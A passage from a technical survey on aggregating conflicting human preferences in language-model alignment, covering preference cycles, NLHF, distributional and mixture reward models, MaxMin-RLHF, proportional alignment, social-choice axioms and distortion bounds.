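Common ways of collecting labels make cycles hard to see. InstructGPT's annotators ranked whole sets of answers, and the pairs taken from one ranking are always transitive. Preferences calculated from one person's separate ratings are always transitive too. When each pair gets one label from whichever annotator is available, researchers can't distinguish a cycle in one person's preferences from disagreement between people.

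*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions but doesn't report how often they form cycles. Nearly all of them come from a dataset that infers preferences from the votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange posts. A post counts as preferred to another if it was written later but has a higher score. Because each post has one score, these preferences can't form a cycle, even if the voters' own preferences do.

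Jahan and colleagues measured cycles in AI judges. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of the cases they could test, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. A judge that has a fixed ranking but errs at random on a share $e$ of comparisons produces a cycle in $e(1-e)$ of all sets of three. Random errors on about 5%, 14% and 19% of comparisons could therefore explain these rates. Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 also lost about two percentage points of accuracy when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, while GPT-4o did not. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looks for cycles in Llama 3 judges and varies the order of the answers to limit bias from answer order. Neither study shows how often people's judgments form cycles.

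To measure that, researchers would have to show the same people all three pairs from a set of three responses, then repeat the pairs later to separate stable cycles from one-time mistakes. To find cycles in majority preferences, they would also need many people to judge each pair. Until someone does this, the case for NLHF rests mostly on the possibility of cycles.

### Is a random answer fair?

With the three equal groups of the Condorcet paradox, always choosing A gives one group its favorite answer and another its least favorite. The lottery gives every group its first, second and third choice equally often. This is why people draw lots for something they can't share, and it is a reason to randomize when no group has a better claim than the others.

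When the groups differ in size, the lottery no longer follows the number of people who favor each answer.

| Ranking | Share of people | Favorite | How often NLHF gives the favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | A | 50% |
| B, C, A | 35% | B | 20% |
| C, A, B | 25% | C | 30% |

More people favor B than C, yet the policy gives C more often. B's probability depends only on how narrowly C beats A, because the lottery balances the answers, not the groups, against each other. The policy may also never give an answer that belongs to a cycle. In a four-answer example from Liu and colleagues, one answer beats another by 2 to 1 but has a probability of zero, while the answer it beats has a probability of one third.

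NLHF also doesn't help an ordinary minority. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the solution without a penalty gives that answer every time, and the other 49% never get the one they prefer. A penalty softens this only by keeping the policy closer to where it started. The lottery doesn't depend on how strongly people hold their preferences, although Gölz and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee on the average utility that NLHF delivers.

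Whether randomizing is acceptable also depends on the question. A chatbot that picks one of three good recipes at random wrongs nobody. But a user who asks how to discipline a pet has a fair complaint if the chatbot randomly picks an answer that most people would reject in favor of another, especially since it doesn't disclose that it chose the answer at random. If a policy had access to the user's own ranking, it could give that user's favorite answer, and the cycle in the group's majority preferences would no longer matter.

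## Models that represent several sets of preferences

To give each user the answer they prefer, a developer has to learn several sets of preferences from the labels, then work out which set fits the user. Ordinary preference labels often contain too little information for the developer to learn the separate sets.

### What the labels have to contain

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider a pair of answers on which annotators split 50–50. The annotators may form two camps with firm, opposite preferences. They may all be undecided, each as likely to pick one answer as the other. Or they may be indifferent, and would have called a tie or skipped the question if the form had let them. A developer might serve the camps separately in the first case, average out the random variation in choices in the second, and have the model ask users what they want in the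 third. No method can reliably tell these cases apart from one forced choice per anonymous annotator, however many annotators there are.

Asking the same person again, which exposes unstable answers, also separates the firm camps from the other two cases. Let $\tau$ measure how much people's stable preferences differ on a pair. It is 0 if everyone has the same chance of choosing the first answer and 1 if two equal camps always choose opposite answers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

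$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{between}}$ is how often two different people disagree and $D_{\text{within}}$ is how often one person's two answers disagree. With firm camps, these rates are 50% and 0%, so τ is 1. With undecided people, both are 50% and τ is 0. Indifferent people also produce a τ of 0 if they flip a mental coin each time, so identifying them takes an option to abstain.

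The proof assumes that people don't just repeat a choice from memory, and it treats each pair of answers separately. The simulations used 512 single labels for each pair, plus up to 64 repeated labels and 64 for which people could abstain. Real datasets have far fewer labels per pair, so a developer would have to pool similar pairs.

Repeating a question shows how firmly people are divided, but not which of their preferences go together. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers: short and formal, short and casual, long and formal, and long and casual.

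| Population | Half the people rank the answers | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First | short formal, short casual, long formal, long casual | the reverse |
| Second | short casual, short formal, long casual, long formal | the reverse |

A ranking and its reverse split every pair evenly, so all six pairs come out at 50% in both populations. Repeating a question doesn't distinguish the populations either, because everyone's preferences are firm. Asking each person two different questions does distinguish them. In the first population, people who choose the short formal answer over the short casual one also choose it over the long formal one. In the second, those who make the same first choice prefer the long formal answer to the short formal one.

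### What DPO needs to know about annotators

The simplest use of linked labels is to improve a single policy. Shirali and colleagues want DPO to follow people's average utility, which it fails to do because the logistic function is nonlinear. In the earlier example with two equally common types, one gains 3 from an answer and the other loses 1, so the average gain is 1. A person who gained 1 would choose the answer 73.1% of the time, but the mixed population chooses it only 61.1% of the time, so DPO fits a gain of 0.45.

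Their correction adds a term for how much people differ:

$$P(y_2 \succ y_1) \approx \sigma(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

Here $h$ is the average difference in utility between the answers, $V$ is the variance of that difference across people, and $\sigma''$ measures how the logistic curve bends at $h$. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term.

Standard estimation methods can't recover $V$ from anonymous labels, but they can if each label comes with another from the same annotator. The developer trains a second model to predict how likely one person is to make two given choices, then gives it the same comparison twice. In the example, the probability that one person chooses the answer both times is 49.0%. If everybody had the same 61.1% chance of choosing it, that probability would be 37.3%. The difference of 11.7 points is the variance in people's chances of choosing the answer, and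 dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives a $V$ of 3.0. This is a rough estimate, since the true variance is 4, but the corrected formula predicts that the population will choose the answer 59.4% of the time, which is much closer to 61.1% than the uncorrected 73.1% is.

The annotators don't have to judge the same pair twice, because the second model generalizes from pairs of different questions. This avoids the problem of annotators remembering their earlier judgment, but the result depends on how well the model generalizes. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction on an artificial problem with 40 prompts, 40 answers and three types of user. DPO favored a compromise between the types, while the corrected version favored the answers with the highest average utility.

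Shirali and colleagues' exact method needs far more data because it uses panels with one annotator of each type and learns only from those where everyone agrees. If each type chooses at random between two answers, 12.5% of panels agree with four types and 0.2% with ten. Even if every type has an 80% chance of choosing the same particular answer, agreement falls from 41% of panels with four types to 11% with ten. They therefore suggest a less direct method, in which the developer trains a reward model for each type, averages their scores, relabels the data with that average and runs ordinary DPO. This uses every label, but the developer has to know each annotator's type, perhaps from a questionnaire, and pay to train and store a model for each type.

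### A range of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning, the method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, needs no information about annotators. Its input is ordinary pooled labels. In one version, the reward model outputs two numbers for each answer, a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, which describe a bell curve of the utilities that different people might assign to it. The loss for a label is

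$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_w - m_l}{\sqrt{s_w^2 + s_l^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a probability, and the subscripts mark the winning and losing answers. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations together. A second version, called categorical, replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of several fixed utility levels, so it can represent two separate peaks.

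Comparing an answer with many others can reveal its spread, but a single pair can't, because doubling both the difference in means and the standard deviations leaves the predicted split unchanged. Suppose two answers both have a mean of 0, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other, more divisive, has 3. Against a worse answer with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the first wins 92% of the time and the divisive one 74%. Against a better answer with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation of 1, they win 8% and 26%. A divisive answer's results are therefore closer to even against both better and worse answers.

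An answer that people find hard to judge shows the same pattern, so a wide spread doesn't prove that people have different values. The loss also treats the utilities of the two answers as independent, although the same person judges both. The model can learn that opinions on an answer vary widely, but not which opinions belong to the same person, so it can't distinguish the two populations in the table above.

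The researchers first tested the method on options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equaled its number for everyone. From 0.8 up, it was twice the number for half the people and zero for the rest, so the average utility still equaled the number. Option 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than option 0.7 but wins only 50% of its comparisons, while option 0.7 wins 80%. An ordinary reward model closely followed these win rates, as the Borda theorem predicts. The distributional model correctly gave wide spreads to the options above 0.8.

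To measure hidden context across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of variation in utility that the answers themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m) + \mathrm{mean}(s^2)}$$

If people differed little about each answer, $r^2$ would be close to 1. For the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the mixture of the two described earlier. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. The lower $r^2$ on the mixture revealed the conflict in both versions, although neither had information about which standard lay behind each label. But 0.53 came from the mixture in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other, so a developer who calculated $r^2$ for a new dataset would need the value from a comparable dataset to interpret it.

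The spread can also change which answer ranks higher. In a method they call risk aversion, the researchers scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted utility, so an answer that is very bad by either standard gets a low score. The table shows the results on ordinary prompts and on the same 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks.

| Reward model trained on the mixture | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
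|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring with the categorical version cut harmful choices from 47 to 25, with little loss on ordinary prompts. All of the improvement comes from the cautious scoring, because both distributional models do worse than the ordinary one when scored by their means. The model trained only on harmlessness labels still avoided harmful answers much more reliably. The test covered only reward models, not policies trained on them.

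Cautious scoring would not help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. Mentioning the grant lowers most users' utility by 1, so its cautious score is −1, compared with 0 for leaving the grant out. Cautious scoring therefore favors leaving the grant out, as the majority prefers, even though mentioning it has the higher average utility. The method protects people from answers that would harm them, but it can still leave out answers that only they need.

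### Mixtures and inferred types

To serve the two groups of students differently, a developer needs a separate reward function for each. *MiCRo* (2025) trains several at once on ordinary preference labels, without knowing who gave them. It predicts the population's choices as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

*MiCRo* gives each of its $K$ reward functions $r_k$ a weight $w_k(x)$, and the weights for a prompt add up to one. During training, each label has most effect on the functions that already predict it well, so the functions gradually specialize. A second network is trained to predict the weights from the prompt, because the mix of preferences behind a request for a poem may differ from the mix behind a medical question. Earlier mixture models used the same weights for every prompt. After this training, *MiCRo* adjusts the weights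 to an individual user with a small amount of further information.

Because the labels are anonymous, the learned functions may not match any real group. The two populations with four answers would give *MiCRo* identical data, so it couldn't learn whether a preference for short answers goes with a preference for formal or casual ones.

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, keeps track of who made each choice. One network, the encoder, reads several comparisons by the same user and estimates a short list of numbers $z$ that summarizes that user's preferences. The estimate is a probability distribution $q(z)$, which is wide when the comparisons reveal little. The reward model then reads $z$ together with the prompt and the answer. For each label, training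 minimizes a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second keeps the estimate close to a standard distribution $p(z)$ unless the comparisons support a different one, which discourages the encoder from memorizing individual users. For a new user, the system collects a few comparisons, estimates $z$ and uses it to steer the policy. It can also choose the questions whose answers would narrow the estimate most.

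Comparisons don't fix the scale of each person's scores, so the reward model may score one user's preferred answers 10 points above the alternatives and another's only 0.5 points above. A policy trained for both would learn mainly from the first user. Poddar and colleagues limit this with a classifier that compares pairs of answers and keeps the scores within a fixed range. This makes training more stable but, like dividing each annotator's values by their spread, removes real differences in how much people have at stake.

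The researchers tested the method in three simulated robotics environments and on two language tasks where users had conflicting preferences. In such tests, the researchers know that distinct types of users exist. With real users, preferences may vary gradually, and people may not resemble anyone in the training data.

### Matching the population's split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that anonymous labels can't reveal the real groups. They instead look for a small set of reward functions whose disagreements match the annotators'. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. They call a set pairwise calibrated if the two percentages match for every pair, and measure its error by the average squared gap between them.

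The training data consists of pairs of answers, with the share of annotators who prefer each answer. Training adds reward models to a set one at a time. Each new model learns from the remaining gap between the set's predictions and the annotators' splits, and is then given a suitable weight in the set.

This procedure is an approximation. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt when the developer knows the exact split on every pair. They also prove that a small set can be close to calibrated. The reward functions of $k$ randomly sampled annotators would match each split with an expected squared error of at most $1/(4k)$, regardless of the population's size. For 25 annotators, that is at most 0.01, or a typical gap of at most 10 percentage points. However, developers can't observe the annotators' reward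 functions directly.

In their experiments, the trained sets had a lower calibration error than the best possible single function that picks a definite winner for every pair. That baseline is easy to beat, because such a function in effect predicts 100% on a pair that splits 60–40, for a squared error of 0.16, whereas a single Bradley-Terry model can predict 60%. Small panels also make calibration hard to measure. If four people judge an evenly split pair, chance alone adds 0.0625 on average to the measured squared error, even for a perfectly calibrated set.

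In the example with four answers, a set of reward functions can be perfectly calibrated and still give nobody their favorite answer. Suppose a developer trains two reward functions on labels from the first population but obtains the second population's two rankings. The set is perfectly calibrated because it predicts 50% on every pair. But one function ranks the short casual answer first and the other ranks the long formal answer first, while everyone in the first population most wants either the short formal or the long casual one.

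Even so, the set contains more information than a single prediction of 50%. Pan and colleagues merge all annotators into one soft label and score their model on divided pairs by how close its prediction is to 50%. A model with no information about the answers would predict 50% and score perfectly.

Halpern and colleagues train a separate policy for each reward function and suggest three ways to use the policies. A chatbot can show the user several answers or combine them into one, which suits open-ended advice. It can select the policy that best matches a preference the user has stated. Or it can pick a policy at random according to the weights, so that the variety of answers across many requests reflects the population's views. A user who asks only once would still see a single answer, which may not suit them.

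### The limits of personalization

The accuracy of a personal model depends on how many comparisons the user has made. *One for All* (2022) studies users who prefer whichever item lies closer to their ideal point in a space of features. Users have different ideal points but share one way of measuring distance. With 10 features, the shared measure has 55 unknown numbers and each ideal point adds 10. One user alone would need at least 65 comparisons to determine these numbers, while 100 users together would need about 11 each. These minimums apply when each comparison gives the exact difference in distance, and a choice between two answers gives much less information.

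Assigning a user to a known type is easier. Suppose users of one type pick short answers 90% of the time, users of the other pick long ones 90% of the time, and both types are equally common. After a user picks the short answer twice, the probability that they belong to the first type is 99%. If users pick their preferred length only 60% of the time, that probability is 69%. Users of a rare type also take longer to identify. If just 5% of users belong to the first type and they pick short answers 90% of the time, one short choice raises the probability that a user belongs to it to 32%, so the best guess is still the majority type.

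A small group may not get a reward function of its own. Suppose a population contains two groups of 49% each, who choose an answer 75% and 45% of the time, and a third group of 2% who never choose it. With a single reward function, the average loss is 0.678. Adding a second reward function lowers the loss to 0.660 if it fits only the 2%, and to 0.624 if it separates the two large groups and leaves the 2% with one of them. A model that minimizes average loss will therefore separate the two large groups first, even though the smallest group differs most from the rest.

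Adding reward functions helps only if there is enough data to train them. Halpern and colleagues point out that dividing annotators into small groups may leave too few labels for each, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They also propose removing reward functions that disagree too often with the population, to avoid training a policy on extreme views. This filter can also remove reward functions that represent a harmless minority, because it is based on how unusual preferences are rather than how dangerous they are.

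A system that infers a user's type also creates a profile of that user. A student who repeatedly prefers answers about the Pell Grant probably comes from a low-income family, and might not want a company to record or act on that inference. Letting users choose a policy requires less inference, but they need to understand the options, and their choice can still reveal personal information.

Personalization can also strengthen a user's mistakes. In the drug dose example, a shared reward model favors the correct answer because 80 of 100 annotators chose it, but a personal model for one of the other 20 may learn that this user prefers the wrong dose. The same happens when people prefer answers that agree with their political views or praise their work, because the model treats each choice as evidence of what the user wants. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets small partly to limit this, and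 warn that extreme personalization could reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarization. A small set limits how closely a model can follow one user, but a function in the set can still represent a mistake that many people share.

For some questions, a personal answer would be wrong even if the model predicted the user's preferences perfectly. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a broadly accepted standard may matter more than individual taste when truth or safety is at stake. The correct drug dose doesn't depend on who asks, and helping with a burglary affects someone outside the conversation. A developer may also have no information about the user. In these cases the model needs one policy for everyone. Separate reward functions show where preferences conflict, but someone still has to decide how to combine them, for example by averaging the scores or, as in MaxMin-RLHF,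 by improving the result for the group that fares worst.

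## Rules for combining conflicting preferences

Suppose one policy has to serve two groups, 80% of users and the remaining 20%, who value three answers as follows.

| Answer | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 2 |

The average rule picks P. The worst-off rule, which maximizes the utility of whichever group does worst, picks Q. A proportional rule picks each group's favorite in proportion to the group's share of the population, so it picks P 80% of the time and R 20% of the time. This gives the majority an average utility of 8.4 and the minority 1.8.

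If the minority values R at 50 instead of 9, R's average rises to 11.6 and the average rule switches to R, as it does for any minority value above 32. Majority vote and the Borda count still pick P because nobody's ranking has changed. The worst-off rule stays with Q because R still gives the majority only 2. Of these rules, only the average responds to the minority's higher stakes, and only if both groups' utilities are on a common scale, which choices alone can't provide.

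### Helping the group that fares worst

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) turn the worst-off rule into a training method. They sort annotators into clusters and train a reward model for each cluster. Then they repeatedly find the cluster whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score, and train the policy to raise that score, with the usual KL penalty.

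A policy that randomizes can do slightly better than one that always gives Q. If it gives Q seven times in eight and R otherwise, both groups get 6.375 on average. *MPO* (2025) shows that the worst-off objective is a weighted average of the groups' rewards, using the least favorable weights. In the example, these weights are 3/8 for the majority and 5/8 for the minority, so each person in the minority counts about 6.7 times as much as each person in the majority.

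Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a policy trained on a single reward model falls short of one tailored to a particular group, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result, but it supports their method less than the name suggests, because no single policy can match two tailored ones when the groups want different answers.

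In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because a review can satisfy both groups. A larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 and three pairs of groups with different preferences. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the original, in percent, as judged by each group's standard. The ratios are those of group A to group B in the training data.

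| Method | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward model, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

For the minority groups, MaxMin-RLHF's win rate is 10 to 15 points higher than that of the model trained on 10:1 data, and the majority does no worse. But MaxMin-RLHF's own reward models were trained on evenly split groups. Against the single reward model trained on an even split, its advantage for group B is 2 to 8 points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so differences of that size could be chance. GPT-4 also both simulated the annotators and judged the responses.

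The main objection to the rule is that it ignores group size. If the minority shrank to 1% of users, the rule would still choose Q over P. The other 99% would each lose 3 so that the 1% could each gain 6, and average utility would fall from 9.9 to 7.0.

The worst-off rule also depends on each group's zero point, which annotators' choices don't reveal. If the developer added 10 to all the minority's scores, P would score 10 for both groups, and the rule would pick it. The developer therefore has to set the zero points, for instance at each group's average score for the reference policy's answers. The rule then compares how much each group has gained from training, and the group that gained least may not be the worst off.

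### Answers in proportion to their supporters

The exact proportional rule is equivalent to drawing one person at random and giving that person's favorite answer, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship. Pooled preference labels don't contain enough information to apply this rule. In the example, P beats Q, P beats R and Q beats R, each by 80% to 20%. The same percentages would come from a population in which 60% rank the answers P, Q, R, 20% rank them P, R, Q, and 20% rank them Q, R, P. In that population, the minority's favorite is Q, and nobody ranks R first.

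Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, approximate the rule with a limit that the labels do reveal. If only 20% of people prefer Q to P, at most 20% can have Q as their favorite. An answer's lowest win rate against any other is therefore an upper limit on its share of supporters. Their method, population-proportional alignment, gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit:

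$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}, \qquad u_i = \min_{y \neq y_i} P(y_i \succ y)$$

The limits are 0.8 for P and 0.2 each for Q and R, which add up to 1.2. The policy returns P two thirds of the time, and Q and R one sixth of the time each. Whichever of the two populations is real, each group's favorite appears at least five sixths (1/1.2) as often as exact proportionality requires.

The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using pairwise data can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share in all populations, where $M$ is the number of answers. A language model can word a reply in thousands of ways, so this worst-case guarantee is close to zero unless someone first groups the replies by meaning.

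A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and NLHF recommended films that beat a random choice 77.8% and 77.1% of the time, but each gave some film's fans none of their proportional share. The proportional policy gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, and its win rate was 59.9%. An adjustable setting shifts the policy towards answers with high limits. At the far end of the setting's range, the policy matched RLHF's win rate and lost all proportionality.

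They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model. On artificial questions about favorite colors, the least-represented color got 8.8% of its proportional share, compared with zero under DPO. The model's win rate against the original model was 61.6%, compared with 85.7% under DPO. On more realistic prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the annotator, the smallest share rose from 38% under DPO to 50% when the groups differed in preferred style, and from 13% to 14% when they differed in expertise. Kim and colleagues call these results initial evidence and say that measuring proportionality in language models is still an open problem.

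Proportionality counts only people's favorites. If Q were worth 9 to the majority and 8 to the minority, it would have the highest average, 8.8, but the exact proportional rule would never give it because it is no one's favorite. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both guarantee proportionality and always pick the Condorcet winner. If 20 people in 100 prefer the answer with the wrong drug dose, a proportional chatbot gives that dose to one user in five.

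### The axioms that RLHF breaks

Social choice theorists compare voting rules by axioms, which are properties a rule should have whatever the voters' preferences. The table compares RLHF and NLHF without a KL penalty on several axioms. The RLHF entries are for a reward model that can give each answer any score.

| Axiom | Requirement | RLHF | NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If everyone prefers A to B, the rule favors A over B | Yes | Yes |
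| Monotonicity | Moving an answer up in someone's ranking never makes it less likely | Yes | No |
| Condorcet consistency | An answer that wins a majority against every other is always chosen | No | Yes |
| Clone independence | Adding paraphrases of one answer doesn't change the others' chances | No | Yes |
| Proportionality | Every group's favorite gets at least some fixed fraction of the group's share | No | No |
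| Bounded manipulation | A group can't make its favorite certain by misreporting unless it is the whole population | No | No |

RLHF also fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to rank all answers in the same order as the majority preferences whenever those preferences form a consistent ranking. This is a stronger requirement than ranking the correct winner first.

NLHF fails monotonicity in the earlier cycle, where A beat B 60% of the time, B beat C 70% and C beat A 80%. NLHF gave A a third of the time. If A improves and beats B 70% of the time, its share drops to 29%. A's improvement weakens B, the only response that usually beats C, so the policy gives C more often and A less.

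Pareto efficiency seems the least controversial axiom in the table, but RLHF can violate it when using the weighted-sum reward models that Ge and colleagues studied. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that such models also fail pairwise majority consistency, and that both failures occur under any strictly convex loss that can fall below its value at a tie.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that Pareto failures remain possible even with more flexible reward models, whose score is either a polynomial of any fixed degree in the answer's features or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. The paper treats written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters, so a Pareto failure means that an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic gets a higher reward.

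Many violations may be minor, because the reversed answers in these proofs are nearly identical. Such answers get nearly the same score, so comparing them adds about 0.69 to the loss in either order, and training can reverse them with almost no increase in loss. For weighted-sum models, the paper shows that Pareto efficiency is restored under suitable assumptions if the compared answers differ by equal amounts and in every direction equally often, though majority consistency can still fail. Real datasets are far less uniform, but a developer could move them closer to this condition by choosing or reweighting the pairs.

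### How much average utility can be lost

Axioms show that a rule can go wrong but don't measure how much utility is lost. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the method delivers only half the best achievable average utility.

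In their setting, every person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses by a Bradley-Terry model of their own. Someone with utilities $u$ and $v$ for two answers picks the first with probability $\sigma(b(u-v))$, where $b$ is the sharpness of choice. The method sees unlimited comparisons, but only one from each person. Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

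$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

NLHF achieves exactly this value. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this value, and for large $b$ it is at least about $b$, which is twice NLHF's distortion.

| Sharpness b | Picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible guarantee (NLHF) | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
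| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof of the lower bound uses a small minority whose preferences are much stronger than the majority's. When $b = 5$, 2.47% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority nearly always picks A over another answer, and the majority picks the other answer slightly more than half the time. These tendencies cancel, so A splits 50–50 with every other answer. The other answers also split 50–50 among themselves, so no method can tell from these labels which answer is A. But A's average utility is 0.0247 and the others' is 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53.

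At $b = 5$, the majority's mild preferences count about 2.53 times as much per unit of utility as the minority's strong ones, because the logistic curve flattens. If people gave several labels each, a method might use the links between a person's labels to identify the minority. But the bound still holds for any method, including RLHF and NLHF, that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer.

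NLHF reaches the bound because no permitted policy beats it, and the permitted policies include the one with the highest average utility. Let $U_N$ be NLHF's average utility and $U^*$ the best possible. Gölz and colleagues show that for any utilities between 0 and 1

$$\sigma(b(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; b\left(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(b)-\tfrac12}{b}$$

The ¼ is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $b$. After averaging over people and answers, the left side is NLHF's win rate against the best policy minus one half, which can't be negative. So $\tfrac14 U_N \ge \ell U^*$, and the ratio $U^*/U_N$ is at most $\tfrac14/\ell$, which is the bound. The argument also holds if all policies must stay within some KL distance of a reference policy, because the best policy within that distance is still one of the opponents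 NLHF has to match.

RLHF has no such protection, and near a reference policy its distortion can grow exponentially with $b$. Take $b = 10$ and three answers.

| Answer | 99.97% of people | 0.03% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9997 |

Suppose C appears in the comparisons 10,000 times as often as A or B. The reward model then scores A and B almost entirely by how they do against C. Both nearly always lose, but the tiny minority always picks B, so B wins 0.035% of the time, compared with 0.027% for A, and gets a higher score. This does no harm if the policy can produce C. But if the reference policy almost never produces C and the KL limit is tight, training can only shift probability between A and B. The higher score shifts it from A to B, whose average utility is over 300 times lower.

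The example depends on a mismatch between the compared answers and the reference policy's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, as they roughly do if developers collect labels on the model's own answers. If developers also choose the two answers in a pair jointly instead of independently, RLHF's distortion has no limit that depends on $b$ alone. Arena fits the same Bradley-Terry model to votes on pairs chosen this way, so the result also applies to its model rankings.

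A worst-case bound doesn't show how well a method does with ordinary users. In the example with P, Q and R, RLHF and NLHF both pick P, the answer with the highest average value. When R is worth 50 to the minority, both methods average 8, while the best possible average is 11.6. RLHF can also do better than NLHF, even though NLHF has the better guarantee. When 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, NLHF picks A and RLHF picks B. If the 60% value A at 10 and B at 9, while the 40% value B at 10 and A at 0, RLHF's choice averages 9.4 and NLHF's averages 6.

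Because distortion is a ratio, it can also make a small loss look large. In the population behind the lower bound, distortion was 2.53, but the difference in average utility was only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a positive constant to everyone's utilities would bring the ratio closer to 1 without changing anyone's preferences. Because distortion is based on average utility, a method can also have a distortion of 1 and still leave a minority with nothing, as picking P does.

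### A guarantee for every group

If a chatbot has some information about its users, it can give different answers to different groups. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF on each one. But people belong to several groups at once, such as parents, women and people who work from home, and each person can receive only one policy. Running NLHF on every combination of $K$ overlapping groups could require $2^K$ policies, most of them trained on very little data.

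*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method, GLHF, that avoids this. GLHF keeps one mixture of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixtures for all their groups. After a user compares two answers, the mixture for each of their groups shifts towards the preferred answer and away from the other. Groups whose mixtures do better than the current blend gain weight. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds of training.

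With enough data, GLHF achieves NLHF's distortion bound in every group simultaneously. Each group's benchmark is the best single mixture of answers for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, no method can improve on the original bound.

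Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They formed five overlapping groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home, plus a sixth that included everyone. The methods used only one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers measured utility using the ratings of people left out of training.

| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, AI-generated ratings |
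|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal chance of each option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

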